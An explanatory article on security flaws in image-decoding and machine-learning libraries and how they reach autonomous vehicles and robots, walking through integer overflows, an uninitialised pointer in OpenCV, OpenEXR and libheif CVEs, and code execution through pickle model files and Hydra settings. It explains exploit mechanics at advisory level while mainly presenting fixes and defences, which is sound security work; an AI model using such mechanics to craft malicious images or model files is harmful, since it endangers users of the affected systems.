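# Security flaws in machine-learning and image libraries, and how they reach autonomous systems

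## How autonomous systems come to depend on shared libraries

An autonomous system is a vehicle, drone or robot that senses its surroundings and acts without a person controlling each movement. Software handles most of the steps between sensing and acting, and the manufacturer writes only part of that software. A firm that builds delivery robots may write its own route planning, but it will hardly ever write its own code for unpacking JPEG images or multiplying large matrices, because good, free code for both already exists. It takes that code from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that other programs can call. The best-known libraries include OpenCV for image processing, FFmpeg for video, and TensorFlow and PyTorch for neural networks, all of which also run in web services and on desktop computers.

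Shared libraries save developers an enormous amount of work, but a mistake in a popular library can end up in every machine that includes that library, and some makers do not know that their machines include it. If an outsider can trigger the mistake by feeding data to the faulty code, it becomes a security problem, and in a moving machine possibly a safety problem too.

### Three driving systems with open code

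Companies such as Waymo and Tesla keep their driving software closed, so much of what outsiders know about its components comes from open-source projects. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Erfan and colleagues, 2025) compares Autoware, Apollo and openpilot, the three most widely studied of these projects.

Autoware covers the whole driving task, from sensing to control. It runs on ROS 2, the second generation of the Robot Operating System, which is really a set of libraries and tools that separate programs, or "nodes", use to exchange messages. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, divides the task in a similar way but is meant for production vehicles, and it replaces ROS with Baidu's own message layer, Cyber RT, to get more predictable timing. Both projects target Levels 3 to 4 on the industry's 0-to-5 scale. At Level 3 the car drives itself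 under certain conditions, but a human must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car must be able to drive without relying on a human to do so.

The American company comma.ai develops openpilot, which is narrower in scope than Autoware and Apollo. It is a Level 2 system, meaning that it steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. It is only loosely "autonomous", but software still controls the steering, so the same questions arise. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022) examined openpilot on a $999 aftermarket device with one camera and attributed its success to an end-to-end design, in which a neural network handles most of the steps from image to driving path. Autoware and Apollo use a chain of separate modules instead.

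### One camera frame, from lens to wheels

Following a single camera frame is the easiest way to see the dependence on libraries. In a vehicle that runs Autoware, the frame typically enters through V4L2, Linux's standard video interface. The Autoware Foundation's *Integrating cameras* describes how the ROS node ros2_v4l2_camera reads frames from V4L2 and publishes them as messages.

Cameras often deliver pixels in a format such as YUYV, which stores a brightness value for every pixel but only one pair of colour values for every two pixels. Autoware's perception software, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, works with BGR images, which have one byte each of blue, green and red per pixel. At the guide's example resolution of 1920 by 1280, the conversion turns about 4.9 million bytes into about 7.4 million, and the converting code has to calculate these sizes correctly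 for every format it supports. OpenCV and FFmpeg are typical libraries for this step. ROS's published source code for an older version of *usb_cam*, another camera driver, includes both. The *usb_cam* documentation for ROS 2 still describes format conversions, and also describes compression through plugins.

The frame has not yet passed through a decoder, the code that turns a compressed image or video file into pixels, and whether it does depends on how the builder set up the machine. Raw frames are too large for many wireless links, and Clearpath Robotics' *Camera Data Compression*, written for users of its robots, lists JPEG, PNG, H.264 and H.265 among the ways to compress them. A program at the receiving end must then decode the compressed frames with a library such as libjpeg-turbo, libpng or FFmpeg.

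Autoware's documentation is not entirely consistent about whether perception modules accept compressed images. The camera guide describes compression as an aid to logging and states that all perception modules take uncompressed images. But the Autoware Foundation's *Sensing component design* says that perception modules decompress images "when necessary", and its *autoware_camera_streampetr* describes an object detector that accepts both compressed and uncompressed images. In openpilot, the image processor on comma.ai's device works on raw sensor data, so the live camera path needs no image file format. These differences matter because many of the known flaws in image libraries are in decoders, and a vehicle that passes raw frames to its neural network does not run a decoder on live video.

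The Autoware detector next corrects the lens distortion if necessary, copies the image into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), then scales, crops and normalises it. The Autoware Foundation's *StreamPETR for Autoware (camera_streampetr)* gives the resulting image size as 640 by 480 pixels for each of five cameras, and notes that the surrounding program does this work, not the neural network. OpenCV is the usual library when the work runs on an ordinary processor. Preparing the image can take a significant share of the processing time. In TIER IV's *Edge AIのためのDNN推論処理の最適化*, slides from a Japanese company that develops Autoware, preparing a frame for a small detector took 5 milliseconds, running the network took 11, and interpreting its output took about 1.

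Autoware takes the neural network as a file in ONNX, an exchange format for trained models, and passes it to TensorRT, NVIDIA's library for running networks on its GPUs. The first time the software starts, TensorRT builds a version of the network for the particular GPU in the vehicle. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware_tensorrt_common* describes code that Autoware's TensorRT-based packages can share for this step, so even within a single project, many parts can depend on the same library. *Camera Perception*, from the documentation of an older Apollo release, describes a detector that runs on libtorch, the C++ version of PyTorch. comma.ai switched openpilot from a library by the chip maker Qualcomm to tinygrad, a small open-source framework.

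Autoware's detector outputs a list of boxes labelled as cars, trucks, buses, bicycles or pedestrians. Planning software combines such a list with a map to compute a path and a speed. For this step, Autoware and Apollo both use OSQP, an open-source solver for a common class of optimisation problems. In openpilot, the driving network does more of the planning itself. The release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a driving policy that comma.ai trained in a learned simulator to choose its actions.

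Control software then turns the plan into steering and acceleration commands and sends them as messages over the CAN bus, the internal network that links a car's electronic units. For this step, openpilot uses the opendbc library, which holds the message definitions for over 300 car models. According to the *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an outside study of the code, openpilot captures road frames 20 times a second and runs its control loop 100 times a second.

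Closed products follow much the same order, though the libraries inside a finished product are harder to see. NVIDIA's *Video Imaging Stack* describes how DriveOS, the company's software kit for vehicles, receives camera images, corrects the lens distortion, scales and crops the images, and then passes them to deep learning algorithms.

### Upstream, downstream and the code in between

The project that writes a library is *upstream*, and everyone who builds the library into something else is *downstream*. Autoware is downstream of OpenCV but upstream of a shuttle maker that uses Autoware. Fixes have to pass through the same chain as the code, so the shuttle maker may wait for Autoware, which may be waiting for OpenCV.

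Haque and colleagues count open-source libraries as part of an autonomous vehicle's software supply chain, along with commercial modules (such as mapping services), the manufacturer's own code, the systems that build and test the software, the update channel, and the online services the vehicle uses on the road.

A program usually includes libraries that its developers did not choose. For example, the standard ROS plugin for compressed images calls OpenCV to decode them, and OpenCV calls a JPEG library. If a robot's developers install the plugin, the JPEG library becomes a *transitive dependency* of the robot, meaning that it is included only because another library needs it. Such chains can bring in many libraries, and one scan found that Apollo depended on more than 1,500.

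A *vendored copy* is a library's source code that a project has copied into its own, often without a separate package name. It is even harder to notice. OpenCV's source tree has a folder of these copies, including libraries for JPEG, PNG and TIFF images, and whoever builds OpenCV can use either them or the versions already on the computer. If OpenCV was built with the copies, updating the computer's own PNG library doesn't update the one inside OpenCV.

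Some developers respond by cutting dependencies. According to the openpilot 0.11 notes, comma.ai removed six from opendbc, remarking that "the best dependencies are the ones you delete." The two named in the notes, pytest and scons, are tools for testing and building software, so the immediate gain was probably more on developers' computers than in cars.

### Why so much of it is C or C++

A system that takes in 20 frames a second must process each one within 50 milliseconds to keep up, and each frame holds millions of pixels. C and C++ are fast enough for this partly because they leave out checks that other languages make. If a Python program tries to read item 1,001 of a 1,000-item list, Python stops it with an error. An ordinary array access in C has no such check, so the program reads or writes whatever is next in memory.

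Most people who work with neural networks write Python and never see this layer, although a single line of Python can run thousands of lines of compiled C++ inside PyTorch, TensorFlow or OpenCV. Haque and colleagues describe the same division in the three driving systems, which use C and C++ for the parts of perception, planning and control where speed matters, and Python for tools, machine-learning work and the "glue" between components. A team that writes careful Python can therefore still ship a great deal of C++ it has never read.

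### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A *bug* is a mistake in a program that makes it behave in a way its developers did not intend. Most bugs do not affect security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's security rules are meant to prevent, such as stopping the perception software from outside or running their own code on the vehicle's computer. An *exploit* is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years without anyone writing an exploit for it, and it may be harmless in a product that never runs the faulty code on outside data.

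The characteristic problem in C and C++ is the *memory-safety flaw*, an error that lets a program read or write memory outside the area meant for the data. If a program sets aside 1,000 bytes for an image and then writes 1,200, the last 200 overwrite whatever is stored after that area. The program may just crash. In a worse case, the overwritten bytes held a result or the address of the instructions to run next, and whoever chose the 200 new bytes has some influence over that result or over what the processor runs.

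Memory-safety flaws in libraries differ from adversarial examples, the better-known way of attacking image recognition. He, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems*, define an *adversarial example* as a normal input with slight changes that people do not easily perceive and that fool the model. The image file is valid and every library handles it correctly, but the network, running as it was trained to, gives the wrong answer. No software patch repairs this, because the code contains no mistake; developers have to change the model or add other safeguards around it. A memory-safety flaw is a mistake in the code, so developers fix it by correcting the library, and retraining the model would make no difference. The two problems can look alike from outside, since a corrupted program may also report the wrong object.

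### The 2017 study of Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch

*Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2017) was early to point out that research on attacks against deep learning was neglecting the ordinary code underneath. It describes a typical application as three layers: the developer's own logic and trained model on top, a framework for building and running neural networks in the middle, and, at the bottom, the libraries that the framework uses for jobs such as reading images. Developers often see only the top layer. The researchers measured three popular frameworks to show how much lies beneath it.

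| Framework | Lines of code | Dependencies | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | over 887,000 | 97 | imported Python modules |
| Caffe | over 127,000 | 137 | libraries listed by the Linux tool ldd |
| Torch | over 590,000 | 48 | required Lua modules |

The dependency counts can't be used to rank the frameworks because they were made in different ways. The ldd tool lists every shared library that a program loads, including those required by other libraries, while a count of import statements can miss the imported modules' own dependencies. The figure for Caffe, which had by far the least code of its own, is probably the closest to a full count.

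The researchers found dozens of flaws, mostly by fuzzing (feeding programs large numbers of malformed inputs), and 15 of them received CVE numbers, the public identifiers for reported vulnerabilities. All 15 were in libraries that the frameworks depend on. Eleven were in OpenCV, and the researchers listed each of those against both Caffe and Torch, which shows how one flaw in a shared library can affect several frameworks.

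They describe three outcomes for an application that meets a malicious input:

- **A crash or hang.** This was the most common by a wide margin, with 12 of the 15 flaws listed as causing a crash or denial of service. In one case a loop in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, never ended when it received an empty list, and a crafted sound file could freeze a sample TensorFlow program that classified city noises.
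- **A changed classification.** A flaw that writes outside its memory area could overwrite the program's answer, or make the program skip part of the model. The researchers inferred this from the code and did not report doing it.
- **A compromised machine.** Using a flaw in OpenCV's handling of BMP images, they took remote control of a computer running one of Caffe's sample programs.

The tests used TensorFlow 1.2.1, Caffe 1.0 and Torch7, so the findings about particular versions are now historical.

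The researchers did not test a vehicle, and it is less clear how far the argument applies to vehicles because they assumed programs that read their input from files or a network. They acknowledged that a directly connected camera significantly reduces the attack surface (all the points where outside data can reach a system's code), though someone could still tamper with the sensor. If a sensor sends its data to a cloud server, an attacker could work out the protocol and send malformed data directly to the server.

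## How a malformed image can corrupt a program

The most serious result in the 2017 study, remote control of a computer, came from a flaw in how OpenCV handled BMP images. A program that opens an image file is not supposed to run anything in it. The decoder does, however, use numbers in the file to work out how much memory to set aside and how much to write there. If it handles those numbers badly, it can write to the wrong place in memory.

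### From header to pixels

Decoders for different formats follow roughly the same steps. The decoder reads the header, a short block near the start of the file that gives the image's width, height, number of colour channels and bits per channel. It multiplies these to get the size of the finished image in bytes, and requests a block of memory of that size, called a buffer. Then it decompresses the pixel data, often row by row, and writes each row into the buffer after the previous one.

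The program usually allocates the buffer on the heap, the pool from which it takes blocks of memory as it runs. The memory next to the buffer is therefore likely to hold other data the program is using.

Whoever makes an image file sets every number in its header. A camera writes correct numbers, but anyone can edit them, and a failing memory card can change them by accident. The decoder cannot independently determine the image's true size. It can only check that the numbers are possible and consistent with each other, and that each read and write stays inside the memory meant for it.

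### A worked integer overflow

Suppose a header gives a width of 32,768 pixels and a height of 32,769, and the decoder uses 4 bytes per pixel. The image needs

32,768 × 32,769 × 4 = 4,295,098,368 bytes.

An unsigned 32-bit integer can only hold values up to 4,294,967,295. If a result is larger, the processor keeps the lowest 32 bits and drops the rest, much as a car's odometer rolls over to zero. Here that amounts to subtracting 2³²:

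4,295,098,368 − 4,294,967,296 = 131,072 bytes.

The decoder requests and receives 131,072 bytes. One row of this image takes 32,768 × 4 = 131,072 bytes, so the buffer holds only one of the 32,769 rows, and the decoder writes outside it as soon as it starts the second row. Neither the multiplication nor the allocation reports an error. A limit on file size would not necessarily prevent this, because large areas of a single colour compress to very few bytes.

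The remedy is to calculate the size in a wider type and compare it with a limit before allocating anything. In C, the check might look like this:

```c
if (width == 0 || height == 0) return ERROR;
if (width > MAX_SIDE || height > MAX_SIDE) return ERROR;

uint64_t needed = (uint64_t)width * height * 4;
if (needed > MAX_IMAGE_BYTES) return ERROR;
```

If MAX_SIDE is 2²⁰, about a million, the product cannot exceed 2⁴², which fits in 64 bits. The conversion to `uint64_t` must come before the multiplication, because converting the finished product would only widen a number that has already wrapped.

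Real libraries use variations on this check. A helper function from the WebP image library, reproduced in iohub's *imageio util*, multiplies in 64 bits, converts the result to the type that the machine uses for memory sizes, and tests whether the value is unchanged. The example above fails that test on a 32-bit processor. On a 64-bit processor it passes and the program requests 4.3 gigabytes, so a separate upper limit is also useful. Pillow's *Limits*, from the documentation of a popular Python image library, gives a limit of 2 gigabytes for a single allocation and rules out negative image sizes.

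OpenCV limits images to 2²⁰ pixels per side and 2³⁰ in total, according to code quoted by scottt (2018) in *Reason for size limit on imread*. One user ran into the limit with an image of about 60,000 by 30,000 pixels. The earlier example exceeds the total by exactly one row, so OpenCV would refuse it. But a pixel limit cannot replace a check on bytes, because an image of exactly 2³⁰ pixels at 4 bytes each needs 2³² bytes, which a 32-bit count would record as zero. OpenCV also has byte checks. One error message in Bleach's *Load huge image* (2018) comes from a function that converts a length to a smaller integer type and stops if the value has changed.

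### The same mistake in current libraries

Integer overflow is an old and well-understood problem, but maintainers were still fixing cases of it in 2026. One was in OpenEXR, the reference library for EXR, an image format from the film industry. OSV's *GHSA-h762-rhv3-h25v* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes an OpenEXR decoder that multiplies a row number by the image width to find where the row starts. The multiplication uses a 32-bit type, so if the image is wide enough, the product overflows and the decoder writes to the wrong place. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34544*, the most likely result is an immediate crash, but the write can also corrupt neighbouring memory blocks, depending on the program's memory layout.

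A bounds check that comes after the overflow may not catch it. *JLSEC-2026-144*, an advisory from the Julia programming language community, covers another OpenEXR flaw, in which certain widths wrap to a small positive number. The later check compares that number with the buffer size and may accept the image.

A bounds check can itself overflow. libheif, a library for the HEIF and AVIF image formats, tested whether a requested range lay inside the data by adding the range's start to its length. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-62292*, the sum could wrap to zero for one tile of a crafted image and pass the test, leading to a copy with a length of one terabyte. The code can avoid this by first checking that the start is within the data, then comparing the length with the data's size minus the start.

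It is also hard to find every instance of these overflows. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-807* records that after OpenEXR's maintainers fixed a batch of them, one line with the same pattern remained and needed its own CVE number and another round of releases.

### OpenCV: a pointer with no starting value

CVE-2025-53644 comes from an uninitialized pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) rather than an arithmetic error. OpenCV can read JPEG 2000 images through a separate C library, OpenJPEG, and it passes OpenJPEG a pointer to fill in with the address of the image's description. In versions 4.10.0 and 4.11.0, OpenCV created this pointer without a starting value. C++ does not clear such a variable, so it held whatever earlier code had left at that spot on the stack, the working memory that functions reuse in turn.

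This does no harm as long as OpenJPEG fills in the pointer. According to GitHub Security Lab, whose researcher Jaroslav Lobačevski found the flaw, OpenJPEG leaves the pointer unchanged if it fails partway through the header. The next part of OpenJPEG's code checked whether the pointer was zero, but not whether reading the header had succeeded. If the leftover value was not zero, the code treated it as a valid address and wrote colour information there.

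This flaw resulted from mistakes in both OpenJPEG and OpenCV, and correcting either one stops it. Sebastian Rasmussen's *opj_jp2_read_header* (2025) adds one condition to OpenJPEG so that the code uses the pointer only if it has read the header successfully. In OpenCV, setting the pointer to zero before the call would be enough, because OpenJPEG's existing test would then skip the writes.

Rasmussen wrote the patch in January 2025. The OpenCV version that GitHub Security Lab tested bundled a copy of OpenJPEG that still had the old code. Google's PDF library, PDFium, keeps the patch in its source tree. Each project that has copied OpenJPEG needs to add the fix separately, unless its own code always sets the pointer first.

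The consequences depend on the program using the library, because the leftover address depends on what that program did earlier. GitHub Security Lab demonstrated a write into memory that the program had already released. The lab considered code execution possible but did not demonstrate it.

The public records can also lead a defender to inspect the wrong library. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53644* (2025), the official entry, refers only to "crafted JPEG images", but the flaw involves JPEG 2000, a different format with a different decoder. The OpenJPEG part of the problem has its own number. In *CVE-2025-54874*, the Linux company Red Hat explains that it takes this part more seriously than a typical crash because a write outside the intended memory can change what a program does next.

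### OpenEXR: a negative length

CVE-2026-26981 is a flaw in code meant to stop OpenEXR from reading past the end of a file. GitHub's *GHSA-Q6VJ-WXVF-5M8C* (2026) gives the example of a 21-byte file. The library has read 17 bytes and requests another 4,096, which would take it to position 4,113. The code correctly detects that this is past the end of the file and tries to shorten the request.

Only 21 − 17 = 4 bytes remain, but the code subtracts 4,113 instead of 17 and gets −4,092. It stores the result in an unsigned 64-bit type, which has no negative values, so the same bits now represent 2⁶⁴ − 4,092, or about 18 quintillion. The library then passes that value to a copying function as the number of bytes to copy.

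GitHub's suggested fix replaces one variable name so that the code subtracts the number of bytes already read. The flaw only affects programs that give OpenEXR a memory-mapped file, which a program can read as if it were already in memory. The stated consequence is a crash, which makes sense because a copy of that length will soon reach an address the program isn't allowed to read.

### libheif: planes of different sizes

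Some formats store an image as several planes, for example one for each colour and one, called alpha, for transparency. The planes normally have matching dimensions, but *CVE-2026-62291 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an image sequence with a main plane of 2 by 2 pixels and an alpha plane of 256 by 256.

libheif accepted this mismatch when it decoded the sequence. The damage came later, if the program encoded the image again. The encoder calculated the size of its buffer from the main plane's dimensions, then copied each plane using that plane's own dimensions. The alpha plane has 65,536 values, and the encoder had allowed for 4, so most of them landed outside the buffer. With the sizes the other way round, the encoder could read outside a plane.

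A limit on image size would not help here, because 256 by 256 is an ordinary size and no calculation overflows. The code failed to compare the two planes. The overflow in the record is in an encoder, so a robot that only decodes HEIF images would not run that code, but a server that converts uploaded pictures might.

NVD lists version 1.23.0 "and earlier" as affected. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-62291*, the faulty code first appeared in version 1.20, and Debian 11 to 13 are unaffected because they contain older versions. A team that relied only on NVD's range could spend time replacing a library that never had the flaw.

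The table lists the maintainers' advisories and fixes for the three flaws. The version ranges for OpenCV and OpenEXR come from MITRE, including its *CVE-2026-26981* (2026), and the range for libheif comes from Debian. OSV's *CVE-2025-53644* links to OpenCV's fix. A commit is a single recorded change to a project's code.

| CVE number | Affected versions | Fixed in | Advisory | Fixing commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
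| CVE-2025-53644 | OpenCV 4.10.0 and 4.11.0 | 4.12.0 | GHSA-cx4p-78p4-x7g7 | a39db41 |
| CVE-2026-26981 | OpenEXR 3.3.0–3.3.6 and 3.4.0–3.4.4 | 3.3.7 and 3.4.5 | GHSA-q6vj-wxvf-5m8c | 6bb2ddf, d2be382 |
| CVE-2026-62291 | libheif 1.20–1.23.0 | 1.23.1 | GHSA-xpw3-9rhw-482x | ac5521a |

### What general protections prevent

Developers can't find every such mistake in advance, so they also use protections that work against whole classes of flaws. Address randomisation is the most widespread. Each time a program starts, the operating system places its code, libraries, heap and stack at different addresses. An attacker who overwrites the address of the next instructions then has to guess where any useful code is, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program.

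Randomisation therefore turns many potential takeovers into crashes. A crash is acceptable for a web server that restarts in a second, but less so for a drone that loses its perception software in flight. Randomisation also does little against an overflow that changes a neighbouring value, such as a stored result, because the attacker does not need to know any address. And a flaw that lets an outsider read stray memory may reveal an address from which they can work out others. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-9573*, about an older out-of-bounds read in OpenJPEG, mentions exploiting "a separate weakness" among the possible consequences.

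A memory-checking build is a version of a program made for testing. AddressSanitizer, the most common tool for making one, adds a check to memory accesses and puts forbidden zones around each block of memory, so that the program stops at a bad access and reports the line of code responsible. It detected both the OpenCV and OpenEXR flaws. In the OpenEXR case, it stopped the program when it encountered a negative length.

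These builds find only the errors that test inputs trigger, and AddressSanitizer can miss a stray write that lands inside another valid block. It also doesn't check for variables without a starting value. In the OpenCV case, it reported the resulting bad write, but only because the leftover address pointed to memory the program had released. Other tools, such as Valgrind, can track the missing value itself. The extra checks slow the program considerably and use a lot of memory, so developers normally run such builds on test computers and ship the ordinary version.

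Memory-safe languages go further, because they keep the checks in the finished program. In Rust, the usual choice for new decoders, the compiler rejects ordinary code that uses a variable before giving it a value, so the OpenCV mistake would not have compiled. The other two flaws would probably have ended in a controlled stop at the first access outside the buffer. The worked example would probably have ended the same way, even though Rust's standard release settings let integers wrap much as they do in C. A controlled stop is far better than corrupted memory, but it still halts the perception software unless its developers planned for the error.

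Rust code can also run out of memory. According to the documentation of Servo, a browser engine, one Rust image library calculates image sizes in 64 bits, and the result may be more than the machine can address. The library lets a program set limits, but according to the same documentation, some decoders do not support all of them, and only the limits on width and height are guaranteed. The developers of Kreuzberg, a document-processing tool written in Rust, added a limit of 64 million pixels because a crafted header could otherwise make the program allocate several gigabytes. Kreuzberg reads the header and rejects oversized images before it allocates any memory for pixels.

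Rust's guarantees also don't cover the C libraries a program calls, or code marked "unsafe", in which the programmer is responsible for some of the checks. A robot whose own code is all in Rust still has OpenCV's flaws if it calls OpenCV.

### Whether a rare format is harmless

Image libraries often choose the decoder themselves, so a robot whose team uses only JPEG and PNG can still be exposed to flaws in decoders for JPEG 2000 or EXR. OpenCV's reference text, reproduced in the robotics library WPILib's *Package org.opencv.imgcodecs*, says that the image-reading function identifies a file's format by its content and ignores its extension. An older programming book on Safari Books Online explains that OpenCV checks the first few bytes, which differ from format to format, and picks the matching decoder.

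A file named "photo.jpg" can therefore end up in the JPEG 2000 decoder, so checking file names does not protect a program. Some images don't even have a file name. GitHub Security Lab reached the OpenCV flaw through `imdecode`, the general function for decoding images already in memory, which receives only the bytes and a few options. The image reader in Qt, a toolkit for graphical programs, also considers a file's contents along with its name by default, according to the source code on Code Browser, though developers can turn the detection off.

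The claim is still sometimes true, because a library can only use the decoders built into it. WPILib's list marks a few formats as always supported, including some obscure ones such as Sun raster, while support for others, including OpenEXR and AVIF, is conditional. The team therefore needs to find out what its own build accepts. OpenCV's `haveImageReader` function tests whether it can read a given file.

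If the robot doesn't need a format, the surest remedy is to build the library without that decoder. Alternatively, the program can check a file's first bytes against a short list of permitted formats before it calls OpenCV, or call a JPEG or PNG library directly. Developers also have to handle rejected images. According to OpenCV's reference, the function for loading image files returns an empty image when it cannot read a file, and a program that passes this on without checking has a new bug.

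## How model files and tensor operations can be unsafe

Loading some model files can run new code because their format allows it, whereas opening an image file can do so only if the decoder has a flaw. A trained neural network consists mostly of numbers, known as weights, but many developers save it in a format that also holds instructions, which a program carries out when it loads the file.

A model can also be unsafe after it loads. It runs a long sequence of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a type and a shape, such as 480 by 640 by 3 for a colour image. If an operation receives a shape, value or type that its developers did not expect, it can crash the program or write outside its allocated memory, as a faulty image decoder can. Controlling where model files come from makes loading safer, but even a trustworthy model can contain an operation that crashes on an unusual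 input.

### Why a pickle file can run code

Deserialization means rebuilding program objects from a stored file, and Python's built-in module for it is pickle. Pickle handles even complicated objects, such as those of a custom class that contain dictionaries of lists, by writing a small program that rebuilds them. Python runs that program when it loads the file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave this as the reason for pickle's security risks in a January 2026 analysis of model files.

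Most instructions in a pickle program only create numbers and strings or put them into lists. In *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model*, the security firm Trail of Bits singles out two exceptions, GLOBAL, which fetches a function or class by name, and REDUCE, which calls it. Both have a legitimate use, since rebuilding a tensor requires calling the function that makes tensors. But ordinary pickle accepts the name of any function that Python can import, including functions that delete files or start other programs. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the finished object afterwards can't prevent it.

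PyTorch saves models with pickle by default. Its files, which usually end in .pt or .pth, are ZIP archives. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, each archive stores the weights as raw numbers in separate files, along with a small pickle program that describes how to assemble them. The part that can run code may therefore be a tiny fraction of a large model file, and the rest is harmless data.

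A developer can save either a whole model object or only its "state dict", a table that maps names to tensors. PyTorch recommends saving the state dict for compatibility. The state dict is also much easier to load safely, because rebuilding it takes only a few functions.

### What weights_only restricts

PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a `weights_only` option that replaces the ordinary pickle interpreter with a stricter one. According to comments in Android's copy of the source code, the strict interpreter never imports a function by name. It looks each name up in a list that contains the tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few simple containers. If a file names anything else, loading stops with an error. Developers can add their own classes to the list.

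Developers had to turn the option on until PyTorch 2.6 made it the default, which stopped some older files from loading. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki told users that plain state dicts would load as before, but that whole saved models would fail to load unless users switched the restriction off. PyTorch's error message suggests the same fix and includes a warning to use it only for files from a trusted source, which a hurried developer may well skip.

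Teams often cannot edit every call to `torch.load`, because some are in other people's libraries. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` applies the weights-only restriction to every call in the program. PyTorch can also inspect a file without running it and list the functions and classes that are not permitted. This inspection can miss types that the pickle program creates only as it runs.

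Libraries that use PyTorch or pickle do not always keep such protections. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes how NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec, a library for recommendation systems, loaded saved models unsafely through pickle. An attacker could have used this flaw to run code with root privileges, which give full control of a computer.

### Two failures of the restriction

The `weights_only=True` restriction has failed twice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a model file run commands even with this option set. PyTorch had called loading with the option safe on its security page, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, so developers who followed that advice were still exposed.

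Zhou and Song (2025), of Alibaba Cloud, report in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* that the flaw arose because `torch.load` still accepted a second file format, TorchScript, when `weights_only=True` was set. TorchScript stores a model together with its operations so that a C++ program can run it without Python. Zhou and Song found several vulnerabilities in the TorchScript engine and used them to achieve code execution. A strict list of allowed pickle functions could not prevent this, because the dangerous behaviour was in a different part of PyTorch. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

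CVE-2026-24747 was in the strict pickle interpreter. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) credits Zhou with this discovery too and gives two causes:

- **Instructions on the wrong kind of object.** Pickle has instructions that set an item in a dictionary, and the interpreter did not check that their target was a dictionary. Other objects can give "set an item" a different meaning, and for a tensor it means writing to memory. The source comments in Android's copy mention a check that only lists receive appended items, but no such check for setting items.
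- **Sizes that do not match.** The pickle program declares how many numbers a tensor has, while the numbers themselves are in another file in the archive. PyTorch did not properly compare the two. The libheif flaw came from a similar mismatch.

The result was memory corruption, with code execution as a possible consequence. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0.

The flaws scored 9.3 and 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a scale for technical severity, but the scores come from different versions of the scale, so the difference means little. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) both report that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" when it assessed the flaws.

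Updating to 2.10.0 removes both flaws, but PyTorch's documentation warns that `weights_only` does not protect against denial of service and that memory corruption "might still be possible". PyTorch added these warnings in October 2025, three months before the second flaw became public. Even a file that loads without error can contain misleading values. For example, if a program uses a loaded tensor as a list of positions in another array, a wrong position can cause a later out-of-bounds read or write.

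What counts as a flaw is also disputed. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reports a size mismatch that caused a memory overflow despite `weights_only=True`. Cherny, of the security company Cato Networks, sent the finding to PyTorch in December 2025. PyTorch closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after an advisory was published that lists a size mismatch as a cause. Cherny's article does not name the version tested or mention the advisory, so it is unclear whether version 2.10.0 fixes that case. PyTorch's maintainers regard models as programs, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

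### Formats that store only numbers

A format that contains no instructions avoids most of this risk. The best known is safetensors, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Unit 42 describes it as storing only the weights and one JSON object with metadata about the model. The loader reads the sizes and copies the numbers. It still has to check those sizes, as an image decoder does, but it never calls a function named in the file.

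However, such a file does not contain the network's structure, so the program needs its own code to build the network before it can fill in the weights. This is hardly a problem for a finished robot, since its developers know which network it uses.

Autoware uses the ONNX format, which describes a network as a graph of named operations and contains no Python code. However, an ONNX file specifies which operations run and with what settings, so a hostile file could still make a program run a faulty operation.

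| File | Contents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch file, restriction off | weights and a pickle program | the program can call any function that Python can import |
| PyTorch file, `weights_only` on | the same | denial of service, and possibly memory corruption |
| ONNX | weights and a graph of operations | the graph can use a faulty operation |
| safetensors | weights and JSON metadata | other code may use the metadata unsafely |

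### Safe weights with unsafe settings

Unit 42 found the problem described in the last row of the table in three open-source libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, for building generative AI models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, for forecasting; and FlexTok, for encoding images, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Uni2TS and FlexTok had the problem even though they load weights only from safetensors files, the safer format.

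All three libraries also stored settings, such as the type and size of each layer. To turn these settings into objects, they used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains. Hydra's `instantiate` function takes a name and some arguments, and calls whatever has that name. The three libraries used it to build their own classes, but it accepts any function. An attacker who edited the settings could therefore name a dangerous function, which the library would call while loading the model. This is the same risk that pickle files carry, although the settings are in a text file that looks harmless.

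The libraries store their settings in different places. A NeMo model is a TAR archive with a settings file next to the weights. Uni2TS reads its settings from a separate config.json file, and FlexTok can read them from either config.json or the metadata inside the safetensors file. A scanner that checks only for pickle would have missed the settings in all of these places.

NVIDIA fixed the flaw (CVE-2025-23304) in NeMo 2.3.2, and Salesforce fixed its own (CVE-2026-22584) in July 2025. The FlexTok researchers updated their code in June 2025. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used these flaws, although the NeMo flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020.

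The repairs show that filtering functions by name is hard. Hydra's developers added a list of forbidden functions, but Unit 42 found it trivial to evade, because a program can often reach the same function under another name. NeMo instead keeps a list of what it permits. It checks the name, then imports the object and checks what it is and where it comes from. The second check is necessary because a permitted package may itself have imported a dangerous function.

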